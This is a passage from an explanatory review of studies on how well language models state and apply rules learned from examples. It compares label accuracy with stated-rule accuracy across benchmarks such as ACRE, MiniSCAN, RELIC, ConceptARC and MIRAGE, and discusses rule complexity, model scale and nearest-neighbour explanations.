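5. GPT-4 applied the same rule to the same new inputs, with a prompt that contained the rule but not the examples.

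One of the four datasets, ACRE, is a classification task. Each example lists some objects and whether a light is on, and the model has to work out which objects turn it on. GPT-4's rule was a list that marked each object as turning the light on, not turning it on or undetermined. Each of the 100 tasks had six examples and four new groups of objects. The program got 82.5% of the new groups right when it applied GPT-4's rules, and GPT-4 got 77.8% right when it applied them itself.

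In the other datasets, the model must produce a longer output than a label. In MiniSCAN, the model translates commands in invented words into sequences of colours. For example, if "siun" means blue and "mcneilt" means three times, "siun mcneilt" becomes "BLUE BLUE BLUE". In List Functions, the rule changes one list of numbers into another, for instance by keeping only the first number. MiniARC uses small coloured grids like those in ConceptARC.

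The table gives the percentage of new inputs answered correctly, except in the last two columns, which give the percentage of tasks with no mistakes on new inputs.

| Dataset | Program applies the rule | GPT-4 applies the rule | GPT-4 answers from the examples, with no rule | No mistakes, program | No mistakes, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
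| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| MiniARC | 18.7% | 10.8% | 33.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did worse than the program on every dataset. It could not have been using a different rule learned from the examples, because the prompt in the last step didn't contain them. GPT-4's answers must have differed from what its rule gives at least as often as the gap in accuracy, which was 4.7% on ACRE. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4 may have reached some right answers by departing from a wrong rule.

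Most of the fall from 85% to 0% on MiniSCAN comes from requiring ten correct answers in a row. If GPT-4 had a 67.6% chance of getting each command right, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in about 2% of tasks (0.676¹⁰).

Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply each rule five times and took the most common answer, which would have cancelled out many of its errors if they were random. If GPT-4 succeeded only where its rule was right, it applied right rules correctly on about 72.5% of attempts (67.6 divided by 93.3). At least three of five independent attempts would then succeed about 87% of the time, raising its accuracy on MiniSCAN to about 81%, but it stayed at 67.5%. Repeated sampling may have made single answers slightly worse, but the lack of any gain suggests that GPT-4 mostly failed on the same commands each time. Asking it to think step by step didn't help either,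 and on ACRE the share of tasks without mistakes fell from 47% to 25%.

Some commands may have been too complicated for GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues point out that MiniSCAN's rules have to be applied repeatedly, each to the result of another. But a model that consistently misread the rule would also make recurring errors. In ACRE, suppose the list marks a blue sphere as turning the light on and a red cube as undetermined. If both are present, the light must be on. A model might instead answer "undetermined" whenever a group contains an undetermined object, and it would then be wrong whenever the group also contains an object that turns the light on. The overall scores can't show whether GPT-4 did this.

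For List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 wrote its rules in English and then translated them into Python. The translation probably had little effect on the program's scores. When GPT-4 wrote the rules directly in Python, the program scored 72.5% on List Functions and 18.1% on MiniARC, close to the figures in the table.

On MiniARC, GPT-4 did much better when it answered directly from the examples than even the program did when it applied GPT-4's rules. GPT-4 could produce outputs there that its best stated rule didn't account for, as GPT-3 did with labels in ArticulateRules. On ACRE, GPT-4 did better with a written rule than when it answered directly, even though it made mistakes in applying the rule.

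Because GPT-4 had trouble applying rules, it also had more trouble finding them. In a comparison method, GPT-4 took over the program's role, checking its own rules and applying the final one. Its accuracy on MiniSCAN was 46.3%, lower than when it answered without a rule. A model that misapplies a correct rule to the examples may reject it and adopt a worse one.

The other models in the study also lost accuracy when they applied their own rules to ACRE. GPT-3.5 lost 6.5 points, Claude 2 lost 3.4 and LLaMA 2 70B lost 5.3. Qiu and colleagues call this counterintuitive because people can normally use a rule once they have found it. The study didn't measure how much accuracy people lose when they apply their own rules to these tasks.

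### When the prompt contains the rule

All the models in that study date from 2023. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), tested newer ones on a task that needs no induction at all, because the prompt states the rule in full. The rule is a *context-free grammar*, a list of replacements that generates strings. A very small one looks like this:

| Symbol | Replacement |
|---|---|
| S | P Q |
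| P | M N |
| Q | stone |
| M | river |
| N | lamp |

Starting from S and making replacements until only words remain gives "river lamp stone". The grammar can't generate "lamp river stone", because M always comes before N. The model is given a grammar and a string and must answer Yes if the grammar can generate the string and No if it can't. This is a classification task like the lizard task, except that the model already has the true rule and only needs to apply it.

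Petty and colleagues deliberately left labelled strings out of the prompt, because a model given examples could score well by relying on which words are common in the Yes strings, without applying the grammar.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars at random, with up to 500 replacements of each type and strings of up to 50 words. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63.4% and o4-mini, another reasoning model, with 59.2%. The full GPT-4.1 scored only 53.9%, and three small open models scored between 47.9% and 48.8%. They ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so these figures don't show how current models would do.

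Accuracy fell as the grammars grew. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of *branching* replacements, which turn one symbol into two others, such as S into P Q. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time this number doubled, and with nearly 500 branching replacements every model did no better than guessing. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model.

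Some decline is to be expected, because the work grows quickly. With the standard methods for checking a string, the number of steps is proportional to

G × L³,

where G is the number of replacements in the grammar and L is the length of the string. Doubling the size of the grammar doubles the work, and doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight. A model that carried out the method in writing would therefore need far more text for long strings. The models did write more at first, but their reasoning stopped growing at about a tenth of the length they were allowed and then became shorter. They hadn't found a faster method, because their accuracy on the longest strings was close to guessing.

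GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions show their reasoning, so Petty and colleagues could see what changed. They had GPT-5 sort the replies into those that tried to derive the string or prove that no derivation exists, and those that guessed from some feature of the string or grammar. They also checked a sample of GPT-5's judgements against human ones. The models often tried to derive short strings, but all three guessed more as strings got longer. One reply correctly rejected a string, but gave as its reason that the string lacked a particular word. That word wasn't in the grammar, so its presence would have been a reason to reject the string.

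The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, but its length rose and fell in the same way. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a model could write less for other reasons, such as abandoning a derivation halfway.

These results include both slips and the use of other rules. In some replies, the model chose a valid method but made a mistake in applying it. The errors on long strings, however, were systematic. GPT-4.1-mini and the smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, labelled nearly all 50-word strings Yes. "Always answer Yes" predicts those labels much better than the grammar does, so by the definition used for the lizard strings, that is the rule they were using. Someone who tested only valid strings would therefore have found GPT-4.1-nano very accurate on long ones. GPT-4.1 instead answered No to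 most strings of any length.

A model may also do badly because it doesn't understand the question. To test this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned two small Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on grammars and strings with the correct answers. The models' accuracy didn't significantly improve, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for those two models' errors.

The task might have been harder if the strings with the answer No had not been random sequences of the grammar's words. Petty and colleagues recommend using altered valid strings in future tests because they are harder to reject. But a grammar with hundreds of replacements is far more complicated than "contains lizard", so a model can fail on RELIC and still apply every rule in ArticulateRules correctly.

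### Rules and outputs in ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues studied models that find a rule, state it and apply it in the same reply. This is a more usual situation than RELIC, where the model doesn't have to find a rule, or Qiu and colleagues' test, where a program helped choose it. The ConceptARC puzzles they used involve transforming a coloured grid rather than classifying it. An output counts as right only if every cell is correct, so a guess almost never succeeds, but a model that has understood the puzzle can fail by misplacing one cell.

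o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the 480 puzzles in two forms, as numbers in text and as images. The table shows how often each category of rule accompanied a correct or incorrect grid. As before, a rule counts as unintended if it fits the demonstrations but isn't the one the designer had in mind. Figures are percentages of all puzzles, rounded to whole numbers. The models could run Python code.

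| | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, unintended rule | Right grid, wrong rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, unintended rule | Wrong grid, wrong rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude, text | 44 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini, text | 44 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 1 |
| o3, images | 20 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 13 | 33 | 6 |
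| Claude, images | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 14 |
| Gemini, images | 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 5 | 67 | 3 |
| People, images | 54 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 41 |

With text input and Python, o3 stated 275 intended rules and gave a wrong grid for only 11 of them (4%). Python doesn't explain this low rate, because without it o3 gave wrong grids for 9 out of 262. Gemini gave wrong grids for about 5% of the intended rules it stated. Claude did so for 23% (64 out of 276), but up to 20 of those grids may have been wrong only in format, because Beger and colleagues counted 20 more of its answers as correct when they accepted other formats.

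When o3 produced a wrong grid from text, it had usually stated a rule other than the intended one. Of its 117 wrong grids, 61 came with an unintended rule, which fitted the demonstrations but gave a different result on the new grid. A user who read that rule could have predicted the mistake. Only 11 came with the intended rule, so most of the errors were not slips in applying it.

With images, intended rules led to wrong grids much more often:

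- o3: 94 of 192 intended rules, or 49%
- Claude: 50 of 69, or 72%
- Gemini: 91 of 113, or 81%

Many of these errors seem to come from misreading the image. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused the numbers that stand for colours. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image replies, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Models also did worse at acting on an answer than at naming it in the *HERO'S JOURNEY* games, although those games use text.

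The effect of giving o3 access to Python supports this explanation. Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 30% of the image puzzles but got only 6% of the grids right. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% and got 29% of the grids right, increases of 10 and 23 percentage points. Beger and colleagues think Python helped because it let o3 use image-processing software to read the grids. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment too, a model that already had a good rule did better when a program did part of the work.

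Beger and colleagues also judged whether each rule described the grid that came with it. For every model and both forms, it did in more than 92% of the replies they could assess. The rate could be this high even though many intended rules came with wrong grids, because the graders allowed for errors that seemed to come from misreading the image. A grid with the right change but the wrong dimensions could still count as matching its rule. The models therefore seldom stated one rule and visibly followed another, but the figure is little evidence of how precisely they followed the rules they stated.

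A correct grid was also weaker evidence of the intended rule when it came from a model than from a person. When the puzzles were given as text, 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was 7%, or 9% excluding rules that nobody could classify. In one puzzle about three-dimensional stacks, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on all the demonstrations and would have worked on every test grid, but it would fail if another shape filled a smaller share. In another puzzle, only two outputs were plausible, so a model with the wrong rule could still be right about half the time.

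The human figures are not enough to tell whether people apply their rules better than models do. The participants saw images, got 73% of the grids right and wrote down a rule only when their grid was right. The 41% in the last column of the table combines the 27% of puzzles that people got wrong with another 14% where their rules were missing or unclear. Some people probably understood the change but drew it carelessly, and the data can't show how many.

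The models' rules also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text puzzles three times without Python. Each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles, even though the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed. An unintended rule given in one run may therefore be only one of several rules the model would give for that puzzle.

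### Ten outputs for one rule

A single output per puzzle can't show whether a model applies one rule consistently. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made this easier to study in *ConceptARC at Scale* by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They didn't ask the models to state a rule, so their results show how consistently a model solves a puzzle's test grids, but not whether it would have stated the rule correctly.

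The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. We can compare this with two simple possibilities that would give the same overall accuracy:

| | At least one grid right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every grid | almost 100% | 1.1% |
| Every grid in a puzzle right, or every grid wrong | 63.5% | 63.5% |
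| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

In 70% of puzzles, the model solved some of the grids but not all. This would never happen if it either had the rule and applied it perfectly or had no useful rule. Its errors were not independent slips at one fixed rate either, because it would then almost never get all ten grids right, and it did so more often than that.

A mixture of causes could produce this pattern. Some puzzles may need more careful work, which would make slips more common in them. The model may also have found a rule that works on only some of the grids. Each reply contained a single grid, so the model had to work out the rule again each time and may have used the right rule for one grid and a different one for the next. Faulty puzzles are a less likely cause, because Mondorf and colleagues checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

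One of their experiments suggests that a shortage of examples can cause much of the problem. They trained a small network called VARC on the demonstrations from all the puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right, and it got all ten right in 2% of puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. The extra demonstrations probably ruled out many rules that had fitted the first three. But VARC also learned from them how to carry out the changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding the rules and how much from applying them.

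A more direct test would give Qwen3.5-27B the correct rule in words along with each of the ten grids. If it then solved nearly all of them, its original errors came mainly from using other rules. If it still failed on many, a correct statement from the model would be a poor guide to its outputs.

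## How the gap changes with rule complexity and model scale

GPT-4 stated an equivalent rule for 44% of the simpler "wudsy" rules but for none of the quantified ones, which suggests that the gap between labels and stated rules widens as rules get more complex. On ArticulateRules, GPT-4 stated 72% of its rules correctly, compared with 7% for GPT-3, which suggests that the gap narrows as models get larger. Neither comparison is conclusive, because more than one thing changed in each.

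### What makes a rule complex

The simplest measure of complexity is a count of conditions or operators. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) used an invented word, "bnik", to stand for rules about how many objects in a set someone has. They measured each rule's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest formula. "Fewer than 5" needs one operator (x < 5), and "between 5 and 10" needs three (x > 5 and 10 > x). They used the shortest formula because a redundant condition, as in "fewer than 5 and fewer than 6", makes a formula longer without changing the rule.

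They also discarded any rule that gave nearly the same labels as a simpler one. Otherwise a model that had learned only "more than 5" would get almost every label right for "more than 5 but not 7", and its score would be weak evidence that it had learned the longer rule.

Each prompt contained ten True and ten False examples. As the rules grew from one operator to five, average accuracy on new cases fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. The other two models also did worse on longer rules. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to state the rules, so we don't know whether longer rules were also harder to state.

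An operator count depends on which operators the formula may use. "Circle or blue, but not both" needs one operator if "exclusive or" is available. It needs four if the formula can use only "and", "or" and "not": (circle or blue) and not (circle and blue).

Rules with equal counts can also differ in kind. "Large and blue" and "large or blue" have one operator each, but only the first requires both features. "The only blue object" mentions one colour, but whether an object fits the rule depends on the other objects in the group. Another rule may be simple apart from one exception, such as a weapon that defeats chirurgeons of any class.

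### Changing only the operator

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) compared three ways of combining conditions. Each input lists seven or eight attributes, each of them low, medium or high. A rule sets conditions on up to four attributes, such as "attribute 2 is high" or "attribute 5 is low or medium". An input is True if it meets all the conditions (AND), at least one (OR), or at least m of them (m-of-K). The models didn't have to work out which of the three applied.

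Liu and colleagues showed four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 examples of each rule, half of them labelled True. They checked that the examples ruled out every other rule of the kind they were considering. They then measured the accuracy of each model's labels for new inputs and the accuracy of labels based on its stated rule. The table averages the four models' published scores.

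| Operator | Model's labels | Labels from its stated rule | Gap in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 76.3% | 57.3% | 19.0 | 72% |
| OR | 75.0% | 50.5% | 24.5 | 98% |
| m-of-K | 69.8% | 51.5% | 18.3 | 92% |

The gap in percentage points is slightly smaller for m-of-K than for AND, although the stated m-of-K rules were nearly worthless. Half of the test inputs were True, so guessing would score 50%. If a model states a useless rule, the gap is therefore only 20 points when it labels with 70% accuracy, and only 5 points when it labels with 55% accuracy. If more complex rules push label accuracy towards chance, the gap will shrink even if the stated rules get worse.

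The last column corrects for this by dividing the gap by the part of label accuracy that exceeds chance:

share lost = (L − S) / (L − 50%),

where L is the accuracy of the model's labels and S is the accuracy of its stated rule. This measure becomes unreliable when L is close to 50%. If S is 50.5%, the share lost is 75% when L is 52% but only 50% when L is 51%, and a small test can't distinguish those two values of L. It is safer to compare rules that the model labels equally well.

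Label accuracy was nearly the same for AND and OR rules, at 76% and 75%. The stated AND rules kept some of that accuracy, while the stated OR rules kept almost none. This is the best evidence that the operator affects how well models state a rule, separately from how well they apply it when labeling.

The models rarely stated a whole rule correctly with any operator. Qwen2.5-72B stated an equivalent rule for 6% of the AND problems, and every other combination of model and operator scored zero. The models usually included too many attributes, listing between 6.6 and 7.5 as relevant on average, which is nearly all of them.

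When Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes mattered, the models stated between 19% and 84% of AND rules correctly but still no OR or m-of-K rules. In principle, an OR rule should be as easy to find as an AND rule, because every True example of an AND rule meets all the conditions and every False example of an OR rule fails all of them. A solver could therefore use the same method with the labels swapped. The models may have relied too much on the True examples, as GPT-4 seemed to do in the "wudsy" task when it listed features of objects labeled True.

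### Four rule forms in text games

The text games that Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026 test more elaborate rules. Besides *additive* rules, where class and role together set a weapon's size, and *compositional* rules, where class sets its size and role its colour, the games have two other forms:

- *Conditional*: class determines what role controls. For a ranger, role determines the weapon's size and the colour is fixed. For a captain, role determines the colour and the size is fixed.
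- *Override*: class determines the size, but a chirurgeon always needs a "great" weapon.

Four *attribute* tasks, one for each of the four forms, involve choosing a weapon. Four *procedural* tasks apply the same forms to extra steps, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion before or after buying the weapon. Six models played 20 versions of each of the eight tasks.

A model could try again after choosing the wrong weapon, so the score for playing combines the success rate with efficiency. For a successful game, efficiency is

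(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers that a player without the rule would have to try and t is the attempt that succeeded. With five possible sizes, success on the first attempt scores 100%, on the second 37.5%, on the third 17% and on the fifth zero. (The paper's own worked example gives 42% for the third attempt, which doesn't match its formula.)

A player with no rule doesn't usually score zero. If it tries the n answers in random order without repeating any, it always succeeds eventually, and its average score is

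(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 1) / (n − 1).

This baseline is between 23% and 42%, depending on the task, and the table lists it beside the published scores. Each pair of figures is the score for playing followed by the score for stating the rule, both out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest average on both.

| Task | Random order, playing only | Average of six models | GPT-OSS-120B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
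| Attribute, additive | 32 | 45 / 27 | 85 / 47 | 63 / 71 |
| Attribute, compositional | 23 | 58 / 40 | 91 / 80 | 75 / 79 |
| Attribute, conditional | 29 | 31 / 4 | 38 / 20 | 57 / 64 |
| Attribute, override | 36 | 53 / 15 | 70 / 42 | 78 / 100 |
| Procedural, additive | 42 | 40 / 16 | 45 / 45 | 61 / 71 |
| Procedural, compositional | 36 | 3 / 9 | 3 / 42 | 57 / 57 |
| Procedural, conditional | 42 | 12 / 0.5 | 26 / 0 | 62 / 57 |
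| Procedural, override | 36 | 19 / 17 | 47 / 53 | 58 / 71 |

The models did worst at stating conditional rules. But on the conditional weapon task they also played only about as well as someone trying weapons in random order, so there is little sign that they had learned a rule they couldn't state. The gap is clearer for the override rule, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 83 for playing and 42 for stating the rule, and Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 60 for playing and 0 for stating it.

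A player can do well on some override games without knowing the full rule. Suppose the guardian is both a merchant and a chirurgeon, a combination missing from the examples. The examples show other merchants beaten by long weapons and other chirurgeons beaten by great weapons. A player who tries those two weapons in random order will score 67 on average. This strategy might explain Gemini's result, although nobody has tested whether it does.

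On the procedural compositional task, GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite, scoring 42 for stating the rule but only 3 for playing.

Tasks for different rule forms also differed in their number of examples and possible answers (three to nine of each), so we can't attribute all the differences in scores to the form of the rule.

### People's lead over the models

On average, people scored 13 points higher than the strongest model at playing and 30 points higher at stating the rule. In the published scores, the lead in playing comes entirely from the procedural tasks. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 71 on the four attribute tasks, slightly above people's 68, but 30 on the procedural tasks, where people averaged 60. People's lead in stating the rule was about 30 points on both kinds of task.

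These comparisons are rough because only seven people took part and they saw only one version of each task. One more person stating a rule correctly would raise the human score for that task by 14 points. Zheng and colleagues also limited each model reply to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room to work out a complicated rule.

### Playing well without stating the rule

The correlation between playing well and stating the rule was 0.54 overall. It was 0.72 on the attribute tasks but only 0.36 on the procedural ones, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Some of the overall correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both playing and stating the rule.

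Many of the 48 model-task combinations had scores near zero for stating the rule, but their scores for playing varied widely. On the procedural additive task, Llama-4-Maverick scored 0 for stating the rule and 42 for playing, the same playing score as trying answers in random order. Gemini scored 60 for playing on the override task, where random order would score only 36, so random choice can't explain its result.

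To test whether GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were using the rule, Zheng and colleagues gave them none of the examples needed to identify it, a third of them, two-thirds, all of them, or twice as many. A model that uses the rule should improve until it has enough examples to identify the rule, then level off. Scores followed this pattern on four tasks: compositional weapons, override weapons, additive procedures, and override procedures.

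On the conditional weapon task, scores peaked with an incomplete set of examples and then fell. The chance of being right by copying a weapon from the examples rose and fell in the same way, so the models were probably copying. More examples can make the rule easier to find but copying less successful, because they show more different weapons.

A model can't solve the compositional tasks by copying, because the correct combination never appears in the examples. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini scored 91 and 93 on compositional weapons, which is therefore the strongest evidence in the study that a model used the rule. They also scored 80 and 60 for stating the rule, the highest rule score for each model.

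### Answering directly or acting over several steps

Because a model may identify the right weapon but make a mistake before using it, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B to name the weapon or extra step in a single reply. On the attribute tasks, each model's accuracy exceeded its score for playing, by 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 20 points for Qwen3.5-27B. On the procedural tasks, accuracy was 27 points higher than the playing score for GPT-5.4-mini but 11 points lower for Qwen3.5-27B.

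Playing scores include partial credit for later attempts, while a direct answer gets only one attempt. A model that could produce the right answer equally often in both formats should score at least as high when playing, so the positive differences probably understate how much the extra steps hurt. Qwen3.5-27B's negative difference may mean only that it found some answers by trying again.

A model can therefore score low at playing even though it has learned the rule, which makes the gap look smaller or even reverses it. Familiar words had little effect by comparison. Replacing the names with nonsense syllables made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini's scores, and Qwen3.5-27B played the attribute tasks 13 points better with them.

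### What each kind of complexity changes

The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of complexity. More operators make labels less accurate, but Wang and colleagues didn't test stated rules. Changing AND to OR makes stated rules worse even when label accuracy stays about the same.

When an object's label depends on other objects, models become less accurate at both labeling and stating the rule, as GPT-4 did on the quantified "wudsy" rules. We can't tell from those results how much of the drop in correct statements came from failing to learn the rule. When a rule has an exception, a model seems able to perform well without stating the rule correctly, but the only direct evidence comes from override tasks with a few examples and four possible answers.

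### Larger models and newer models

The models being compared usually differ in more than size. The rise from 7% to 72% that Sherburn and colleagues found could reflect the different rules used for each model, GPT-4's instruction tuning, its size or all three. Zheng and colleagues used the same tasks for all six models, but the models came from five developers, who trained them differently.

Newer training can matter more than size. On Mondorf and colleagues' ConceptARC-style puzzles, larger models did better within each family, but Qwen3-32B solved 10.5% of test grids while the newer and smaller Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5%. Prompting can also have a large effect. When Zheng and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B propose several rules and check them against the examples before playing, its score on compositional weapons rose from 42 to 87, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 91.

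Liu and colleagues showed that a fairly small model can learn to state rules that much larger models can't. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on m-of-K rules, using correct statements and labels. It then stated 97% of new m-of-K rules correctly and labelled new inputs with 98% accuracy. It also correctly stated 94% of AND rules and 98% of OR rules, although the training included neither. Without this training, the 72-billion-parameter version stated no m-of-K or OR rules correctly.

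Fine-tuning the small model only on correct statements raised its score for stating m-of-K rules to 96% but lowered its label accuracy from 64% to 50%, no better than chance. The small model was evidently large enough to state these rules, but we can't infer from this result how size affects models without such training.

### Direct and asked-for judgements of grammar

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) offers a better comparison of model sizes, although it tests knowledge of grammar from training instead of rules learned from examples. It uses 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair has an agreement error, as in "many details remains". The direct test checks whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, and the other test asks the model which sentence is correct. The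 model never has to state a rule, so the gap between the two tests is only loosely comparable to the one in the lizard task.

They tested base and post-trained versions at several sizes. These are the results for Gemma 3, averaged over languages:

| Size | Base, direct | Base, asked | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.3% | 49.6% | 68.0% | 54.7% |
| 4 billion | 81.4% | 60.0% | 74.4% | 65.6% |
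| 12 billion | 83.5% | 65.9% | 77.9% | 72.2% |
| 27 billion | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |

The gap between direct accuracy and accuracy on the question narrowed with model size, from 28 to 11 points for the base models and from 13 to 5 for the post-trained ones. The post-trained model had a smaller gap at every size, partly because post-training lowered direct accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, it lowered direct accuracy by 9 points and raised accuracy on the question by 5, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that a model has become better at reporting what it knows.

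Other families followed different patterns. The gap for post-trained Llama 3 models stayed between 21 and 22 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen 3, it was 20 points at the smallest size, rose to 28 at 8 billion and fell to 6 at 14 billion. The post-trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 51% when asked, while its base version scored 70%, so post-training seems to have made it much worse at answering.

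Near-chance accuracy also affected these results. In the languages with the most text on the web, the gap for post-trained Gemma 3 fell from 23 to 4 points as model size increased. In the languages with the least, it was about 4 points at the smallest size and 5 at the largest. The smallest model's gap was small in these languages because its direct judgements were already close to chance, so its answers to questions could hardly be much worse.

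Even a comparison within one family doesn't isolate the effect of size. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, unlike the smaller versions, which use all of theirs. Developers also disclose too little about training data and post-training for outsiders to know whether these were the same at every size.

No published study appears to vary only model size and then ask the models to state rules they learned from examples. Such a study would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same post-training and test them on the same rules. It would compare their statements only on rules that all the models apply about equally well. Otherwise, a larger model might state more rules correctly only because it had learned more of them.

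## Why labels and statements come apart

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for a model that labels well but states the wrong rule. The model may label each new input by comparing it with similar examples, in which case it has no rule to report. It may be less accurate when it reasons in words than when it answers directly. Or it may hold the rule internally but fail to put it into words. More than one explanation could be true of the same model, and most of the evidence fits at least two.

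### Copying the label of a similar example

A nearest-neighbour program can label accurately without any rule. Suppose each input is a roll of a red die and a blue die, and the true rule is that the total is at least 8. The prompt shows six labelled rolls:

| Red | Blue | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | False |
| 2 | 4 | False |
| 4 | 2 | False |
| 3 | 6 | True |
| 5 | 5 | True |
| 6 | 3 | True |

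The program places all 36 possible rolls on a grid and gives each new roll the label of the closest example. For instance, the closest example to red 4 and blue 4 is red 5 and blue 5, so the program answers True. It labels 28 of the 30 new rolls correctly (93%). Its only mistakes are the rolls (red 1, blue 6) and (red 6, blue 1), which total 7 but lie closest to True examples.

This program gives a roll the same label as similar rolls, without adding the dice, so that is the only rule it could report. Yet "the total is at least 8" predicts 93% of its labels on new rolls, so a tester who saw only the labels might well think the program uses that rule.

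Changing the examples can distinguish the program from a model that compares the total with 8. If red 6, blue 6 replaces red 6, blue 3 in the prompt, the closest example to red 6, blue 1 becomes red 4, blue 2, and the program's label for red 6, blue 1 changes from True to False. That model would answer False both times.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, looked for this kind of behaviour in language models. Each problem shows short lists of numbers before and after a change. For example, [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7] if the rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the last two. The model either states the rule or gives the result for a new list. Li and colleagues also presented the same changes as everyday stories, Python functions and strings of letters. The table gives results for plain lists with five examples per problem. The first figure in each pair is the share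 of rules stated correctly, and the second is the share of new cases answered correctly.

| Model | Lists of 3 | Lists of 5 | Lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% / 68% | 58% / 63% | 46% / 42% |
| GPT-4o | 41% / 68% | 35% / 58% | 33% / 42% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% / 79% | 22% / 65% | 24% / 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% / 30% | 23% / 20% | 16% / 9% |

Across five models, three lengths and four formats, models did better at stating the rule in only three of 60 comparisons, all of which appear in the table.

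Li and colleagues then increased the number of examples and recorded how many a model needed before it first stated the rule correctly and before it first answered a given new case correctly. In most of the 100 problems, the model needed fewer examples to answer the case than to state the rule. They argue that a model working from a rule should find the rule no later than the answer.

However, a wrong rule can also give the right answer. The six dice rolls above fit thresholds of 7, 8 and 9 equally well. Someone who picked one at random would state the true rule a third of the time but label 88% of new rolls correctly on average (80%, 100% and 83% for the three thresholds). Their answers would be right much more often than their stated rules, even though they always used a rule. Recording the first success also favours answers over stated rules, because a lucky answer with two examples counts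 even if the model gets the same case wrong with three.

### Near and distant examples

A more direct test varied how close the examples were to the new case. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so [3, 3, 7] is at distance 1 from [3, 4, 7]. In some prompts, every example was within distance 1 of the new list. In others, no number in any example was within 1 of the matching number in the new list. These are the shares of new cases that three models answered correctly, using lists of five numbers and five examples:

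| Model | Random examples | All near | All distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15% | 48% | 9% |

Near examples helped all three models, even though they vary less and so should make the rule harder to work out. The weakest model depended on them most.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's success on one case carried over to others. When GPT-4o answered a case correctly from nearby examples, it could also answer more than 90% of the other cases within distance 1 of that case. Its accuracy was lower for more distant cases, and in one setting it fell to about half over the full range of lists. If the model had found the true rule, it should have done equally well at every distance.

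This is good evidence that the model often succeeds only on nearby lists, but it doesn't show that the model has no rule. A wrong rule that works for nearby lists would produce the same pattern, and the model could in principle state that rule. Li and colleagues compared the stated rules with the true rule but not with the model's own answers, so some of the statements they marked wrong may have described those answers accurately.

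Another of their experiments suggests that the models used more than the closest example. Li and colleagues changed one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy on new cases fell from 66% to 15%, and Claude 3.5's fell from 65% to 22%. If a model had copied only from the closest example, the change should have mattered only when it affected that example, about a third of the time. But the models might have taken each number in their answer from a different example, or the contradiction between examples might have disrupted their answers.

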